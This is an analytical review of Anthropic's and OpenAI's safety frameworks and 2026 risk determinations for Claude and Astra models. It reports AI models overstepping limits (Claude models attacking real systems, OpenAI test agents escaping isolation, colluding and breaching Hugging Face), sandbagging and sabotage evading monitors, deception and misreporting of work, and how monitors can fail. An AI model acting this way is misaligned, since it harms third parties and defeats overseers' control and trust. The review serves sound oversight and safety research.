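Anthropic treats its models as if they had crossed CB-1, without claiming to know whether they have. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, that already received this treatment. The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Wrongly assuming that a model has crossed CB-1 does fairly little harm, because the model only has safeguards it did not need.

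For CB-2, Anthropic uses similarity to reach the opposite conclusion, that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below it. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too, and this time the mistake would leave a dangerous ability unrecognised.

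Anthropic asked experts in biology and chemistry to develop catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos 5.1, generally using a version without the usual safety training. The experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

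The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans until someone challenged it, guessed at important quantities, and returned to the same design however they phrased the request. Some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, which is a good reason to think a team would still need an expert to check its work and could not use the model as a replacement for one.

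Another exercise, however, gives some evidence against the determination that the model cannot substitute for specialists. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. The exercise cannot settle the matter, because it involved only five teams and they only wrote plans on paper.

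Anthropic resolved the conflict by judgement, giving more weight to the model's errors than to the teams' scores. It has not said what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but criticizes the November card for this omission. In that round, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. But feasibility scores were still very low, with no team's report above 3 out of 10. Without a stated rule, either measure could decide the outcome.

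MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run larger studies with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May.

Anthropic has limited the harm that could result if its CB-2 determination for Opus 5.5 is wrong. It gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards restrict access to research that could serve both medicine and weapons. Opus 5 had the same two determinations but received only the ASL-3 protections of Opus 4.8. Under Anthropic's policy, the main response to a model that crosses CB-2 would be to extend protections to more uses, and Anthropic has already done part of this for Opus 5.5.

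Tests of a model's abilities, however, do not show whether its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and on learning of it revised its past assessment of risk from known weapons to be less favourable. Its earlier conclusion that safeguards kept the risk low had rested partly on protections that were missing for one group of users.

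### Quick tests and a slow trial

Anthropic treats models as having CB-1 capabilities without proof that they do, because the available evidence no longer settles the question. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, the company explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

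On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, models try to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

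Even the ranking of similar models can depend on how Anthropic runs a test. It recently updated the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version, 0.59 to 0.56, but Mythos 5 scored higher on the new one, 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter for CB-1, but a gap of this size is also not enough to show that one model is slightly weaker than another.

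The obvious remedy is to watch novices work in a laboratory, as Karnofsky recommended. Anthropic supported a long trial of this kind, but found that more capable models are available by the time such studies finish. Hong and colleagues (2026) describe one such study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from genetic material.

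The whole process was completed by 5.2 percent of people with language models and 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

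This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that could matter if many people tried. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 when the results appeared in February 2026, so they apply less directly to that model, and even less to Opus 5.5. A trial like this can still show how well quick tests predict laboratory work, which would remain useful to know after the models were obsolete.

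### AI research

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 met neither test in its threshold for automated AI research. The model was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 but far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Internal measures also did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

Anthropic carries over less of this finding from earlier releases than it does in biology, because it can measure the pace of work inside the company again for each release. But the evidence has become harder to interpret. The July card still had a section on task-based tests, while the Mythos 5.1 card instead reported a newer test called CoBench, company-wide measures of acceleration and a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its rating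 for this risk at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated.

Anthropic uses judgement to decide how much of any speed-up comes from AI and how long it must last to count as sustained. The company also bases its conclusion on not having seen a doubling, which is weaker than showing that none has occurred. This difference grows as the estimated speed-up approaches twofold.

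Anthropic also cites outside testing that agreed with its conclusion about Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, so its work broadly supports Anthropic's determination but does not confirm it.

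By November, the estimated speedup was close to the threshold. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate does not show that Anthropic broke its rule, because the central figure is below 2, and under the current policy a doubling counts only if the trend also seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. But whether the threshold has been crossed now depends on how the company handles uncertainty. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay a model apply only once it has crossed this threshold or is about to.

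### Misalignment

Anthropic carries over its finding on misalignment more directly than its other findings. For Opus 5.5, it writes that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophe is low, as set out in the August report. Anthropic does test each model, but the tests only update an argument it made for earlier models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved its best scores yet on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

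Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that argument as eight claims. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, a bad aim that affects a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
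| 3. Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not found | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that it has not found | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough | Yes |
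| 8. Risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model | Low |

Claims 3 and 6 matter most for a model that hides a general harmful goal. The risk is roughly the probability that such a model exists multiplied by the probability that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic is only moderately confident in the safeguards, so it needs the first probability to be very low.

It offers four reasons to think that hidden pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones each suggest that it is unlikely. Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself, and together they can only if they are reasonably independent of each other.

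### What earlier models can show

The inference from earlier models looks like the weakest of the four, because Anthropic knows about their behaviour mainly through the same kinds of tests and monitoring that it uses on new ones. If those methods can't detect a certain problem, earlier models may have a clean record only because Anthropic missed that problem each time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five earlier models all had the same hidden flaw and that a test had a 50 percent chance of finding it in each. If the results were independent, the chance of missing the flaw all five times would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If every test had the same blind spot, the chance could still be 50 percent, because the later tests would add no information to the first.

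Actual use adds some independent evidence, since people have relied on Claude models for long periods in ways that no test covers, but the record of that use turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR.

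The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, used experience with earlier models as evidence. It could not have taken this case into account because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

This damages confidence in Anthropic's monitoring more than the third claim. A model that attacks a real system because it believes it is in an exercise has not shown a hidden, general aim. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar severity. The record is therefore better now than it was in April, but the search relied partly on Claude, and a model might overlook behaviour that it shares.

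Earlier models' clean record is also less informative if the new model differs from them in a relevant way. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The Risk Report lists limits to its argument, including that models may change suddenly with scale and may recognize tests without Anthropic detecting it.

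The inference is safer because the report covers an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic does not plan to release it. An argument that holds for a stronger model generally covers a weaker one better than the reverse. This helps with Opus 5.5 only if Model 2 is the stronger of the two, particularly at acting covertly.

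Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but could not search the underlying records for more missed incidents.

Inherited ratings can also become outdated quickly. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall. Three weeks later, it raised its general estimate to low, citing the security incidents. This changed one of the main reasons for Opus 5's rating, although the model itself was the same. The ratings are coarse as well. In June, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as very low while acknowledging that it was higher than for previous Sonnet models.

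### Where newer models did worse

Anthropic's thresholds cover only the most severe risks, so a new model can get worse in other ways without affecting any of the three determinations. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5. The decline was mainly in requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. As a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but it also helped with more legitimate security work than the others.

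Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so the results measure the model's own caution and may differ from what users experience. For cyberattacks, the company set its filters to block more borderline requests while it works on reducing false alarms. Mythos 5.1 had also responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic found that safety instructions added to every conversation on claude.ai improved these responses, but the instructions do not automatically protect people who use the model through other companies' products.

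Influence operations deserve closer attention because a regression there coincided with unclear results on a test of ability. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range for its threshold on harmful manipulation. It classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. The equivalent version of Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.1 but higher than Opus 5, which in July fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign alone. Because the Mythos 5.1 result was inconclusive, Opus 5.5's similar score offers little reassurance.

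### Thresholds that changed between Risk Reports

Between its February and August Risk Reports, Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold and made a more substantial change to its CB-2 threshold. According to the review *Claude Opus 4.8*, CB-2 previously applied to a model that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons. Since version 3.3 of the policy, it has applied only to a model that can substitute for scarce human experts.

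The new threshold is harder to cross. A model that saves a capable team months of work but cannot replace its leading scientist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. The policy describes the change as a revision, while the Opus 4.8 system card describes it as a clarification. It is a material change by the definition used here. Anthropic had a reason to focus on experts if the need for them is the main obstacle to making such a weapon, but the reviewer doubts that it is the only obstacle.

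Because of this change, comparing only the conclusions of the two reports is misleading. A level of help judged "not crossed" in August might have counted as crossing the threshold in February. The wording matters for Mythos 5.1 because biologists found that it saved experts meaningful time and generalist teams did nearly as well as specialists with its help. Anthropic would have to assess the same model under both versions of the threshold to show whether the models or the definition had changed.

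## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra models

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra, its next flagship model, Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It released the model two days later. The rules it applied dated from April 2025, and it had announced in August that it would rewrite them. Anthropic, by contrast, has not yet concluded that any Claude model crossed its own thresholds for novel weapons or automated AI research.

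### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

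| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices enough help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help once connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets given only a goal |
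| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In general terms, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model could open a route that has no precedent. OpenAI has to protect a High model against theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

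In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be. For all three categories, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment.

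Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. A model that has crossed a threshold also has a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI expected most releases to need few new safeguards because it could reuse those it had already tested, much as Anthropic reuses its findings.

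The safeguards are good enough if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that this phrase would fit any level of danger and doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. The objection is fair, because OpenAI describes at length the kinds of evidence it would consider but doesn't say how much would be enough.

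### The clause on competitors

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

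The critique mostly welcomes the clause, because a company that has a legitimate way to admit to weaker safeguards may be more willing to admit to them. But it does not trust OpenAI to stay more careful than the competitor, and even if OpenAI did, being more careful than the least careful developer is a low standard. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks because of the moving baseline problem described earlier, since once a competitor has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little risk.

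The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight it gave this risk. In its posts about Astra's rating and release, OpenAI relied on the strength of its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

### What changed from the 2023 version

Version 2 dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. More importantly, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's categories, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unpersuasive and pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. By contrast,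 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework the same year.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", which it studies without setting thresholds. It said it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also split the old model autonomy category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving a model's ability to act alone for long periods, or to copy itself and survive, to research. These changes are all material because each removed a threshold that once called for safeguards.

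OpenAI also dropped its 2023 commitment to have qualified independent third parties audit its test results and safeguards. Under version 2, it works with outsiders if it decides that a release warrants it. The critique calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Williams and Freund made a similar argument for Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause.

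Other parts of the framework became stronger. The 2023 version had one sentence about models that might cause harm of their own accord. Version 2 requires safeguards against this when OpenAI uses a model with High cyber ability widely inside the company, before any customer has access to it. (Zhu's *Silent Revision* counts the changes that OpenAI did not announce.)

### The Hugging Face incident

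In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models whose safeguards it had reduced to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

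METR investigated the models' behaviour and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents, copies of the model meant to work in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers. The episode therefore looks more like cheating on a test than an attempt to do damage, but the victim was a real company. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over it.

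The incident exposed a difficulty in the framework. To find out what an attacker could do with a model, OpenAI has to test it with few refusals, which makes it more dangerous than the version it would release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were down during the incident as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. This is reassuring about its products, but its tests will always need some of the safeguards switched off, so OpenAI has to rely on isolating the test environment and monitoring what the models do.

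OpenAI had gaps in the second of these as well. In August it acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the incident, which raised doubts about who was watching for such risks. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which differ less than the headlines suggest, since both have separate senior people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, while the Financial Times described them as working within existing teams.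 The framework doesn't settle the matter, because it assigns the Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence. It remains unclear whether anyone below Jain still combines the findings on different risks.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it gave the same rating to its GPT-5.6 models, the generation before Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

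Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, strengthened the protection of Astra's weights, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and told the US government that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing down one of its models because of cyber risks.

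On 18 August OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was not a response to Astra's test results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work that had not yet moved to more secure systems.

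The new monitoring uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity surfacing. If a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity.

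*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI's own estimate is narrower, at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing (the computing used to run a model) that it monitors. If half of a project's computing went into monitored inference, the monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. Even that is a large overhead for a safeguard that customers don't see, and developers have quantified the overhead of few other safety measures.

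OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

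One of the two conditions for a Critical rating is that a model can do this in "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI described only a few. The company may have unpublished evidence, or it may have chosen the higher rating as a precaution in a close case. Either would be sensible, since wrongly rating a model Critical does less harm than failing to identify one that is.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

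Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt the development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the Astra activities that fell short of its new requirements and let the others continue.

Read strictly, the rule required more than that, at least once the company had good reason to think Astra was Critical. OpenAI can plausibly reply that it did not reach that finding until 1 September and had specified the safeguards by then, but on that reading the rule required little. The company wrote the Critical standard itself, within a few weeks, for a model it was about to release, and then judged that the model met it. It had meant to update the framework before any model reached this level, which would have let outsiders see the standard before it applied to a particular product.

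### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI defined two dangers that the safeguards had to cover. People might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, and Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second danger applied during development as well as after release.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added filters around the model to limit misuse. Astra responds more cautiously to accounts that seem risky. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned a wider programme for defenders. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

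This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59 percent (1 − 0.915^10). For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99 percent. These are rough estimates because real attempts are not independent, the test requests are unusually hard, and the figures leave out the filters. Even so, refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, so OpenAI needs the other layers.

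The better test counts a model as robust only if it withstands every attempt in a series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind, using automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. Astra did better than earlier models. Because OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, the result suggests that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI relied first on evidence about Astra's behaviour to address the risk of harmful actions by the model itself. One test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post two days later, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a figure of 48 percent for Sol on what appears to be the same evaluation. Neither post explains the difference,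 but Astra's figure was zero in both. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A result of zero failures is convincing only if the model did not realise it was being tested. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added important qualifications to the system card. It explained how this evaluation related to Astra's training and said that the absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also said that readers should consider the result alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

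The second layer is monitoring. OpenAI now monitors Astra in its products much as it does internally, using classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors.

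OpenAI answers that Astra did these things on instruction and that it is less likely than Sol to break rules on its own. That is a reasonable defence if the two layers fail for different reasons. But a model with a hidden bad aim would have a motive both to behave well in tests and to keep signs of that aim out of the reasoning that monitors check, so both layers would fail together. Anthropic's argument about misalignment has the same weakness. The critique of version 2 argued in 2025 that observing a model's behaviour cannot give strong evidence that it isn't scheming.

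On balance, OpenAI has strong evidence that Astra was safer than Sol in most respects, but weaker evidence that it was safe enough, which is the test under the framework. Because Astra was more capable, any failure could do more damage, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean less risk.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

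This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product. It came less than a month after Astra's release, in a market where a delay is expensive, and the reason was the model's behaviour, not a new threshold. Unfortunately, the public has almost no detail. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include a system card for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework doesn't require one, because OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments. The public therefore learns most about the models that passed, although a failure would show more clearly what OpenAI's tests require. Outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to embed in November may be able to see such results.

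### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Outcome | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | Alignment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Critical | Below High | Better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor |
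| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | – | – | Fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released 17 November | Critical | High | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests; more aware of being tested, and better at evading monitors in some tests |

The new model is OpenAI's first public release at the High level for self-improvement. Version 2 requires surprisingly little at that level, only stronger security controls, but OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, but he does not expect these steps to be enough when they matter most.

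OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads this as losing ground, arguing that the tests become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI's card gives this view some support, because the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. This is a mild form of the deception that reportedly contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presumably found GPT-6.2 much better than GPT-6.1, but without results for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem or how close GPT-6.2 came to being shelved too.

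Resistance to jailbreaks also got worse during development, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found a related problem before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders when OpenAI had switched off the surrounding filters. Earlier models had refused in the same test. With the full safeguards on, the model refused throughout. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

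A safeguard that worked in one model was mostly missing from an early version of the next, and a test comparing the two revealed the problem. Anyone who tested only the finished product would probably have missed the change because of the filters. OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next, and this case is a good reason to retest each layer separately for every release.

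### The rewritten framework

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment and take better account of future models and the environments in which they work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of its standards, not simply as a reaction to the break-in.

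OpenAI appears not to have published the new version. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No new framework appears among its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra still uses the categories and levels of version 2. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI described at the time as the foundation of its approach.

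The September post gives an idea of the direction. OpenAI believes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. The new approach would cover whether a model is safe to keep training, whereas Version 2 mostly covers whether it is safe to release. This change fits what happened in July, when models still in testing caused the damage.

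OpenAI's practice currently goes beyond its written rules. It has monitored, delayed and shelved models in ways that version 2 of the framework does not spell out, and most of these changes made its safeguards stricter. But the requirements for a Critical model are scattered across blog posts and system cards, so OpenAI could relax them for the next model without editing the framework or producing a redline that shows the change.

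## Releases with late or missing safety reports

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for the latest Claude and Astra models, so outsiders could question their findings. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without a system card. Google and xAI published theirs weeks later, and OpenAI decided not to write one. In 2026, a related dispute arose over an expensive version of an OpenAI model.

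| Model | Release | Safety report | Commitment said to be broken | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card on 16 April, longer report in late June | White House (2023), G7 (2023) and Seoul (2024) pledges | A report was "forthcoming", and Google had kept its commitments |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some test scores in May | The same pledges | GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" |
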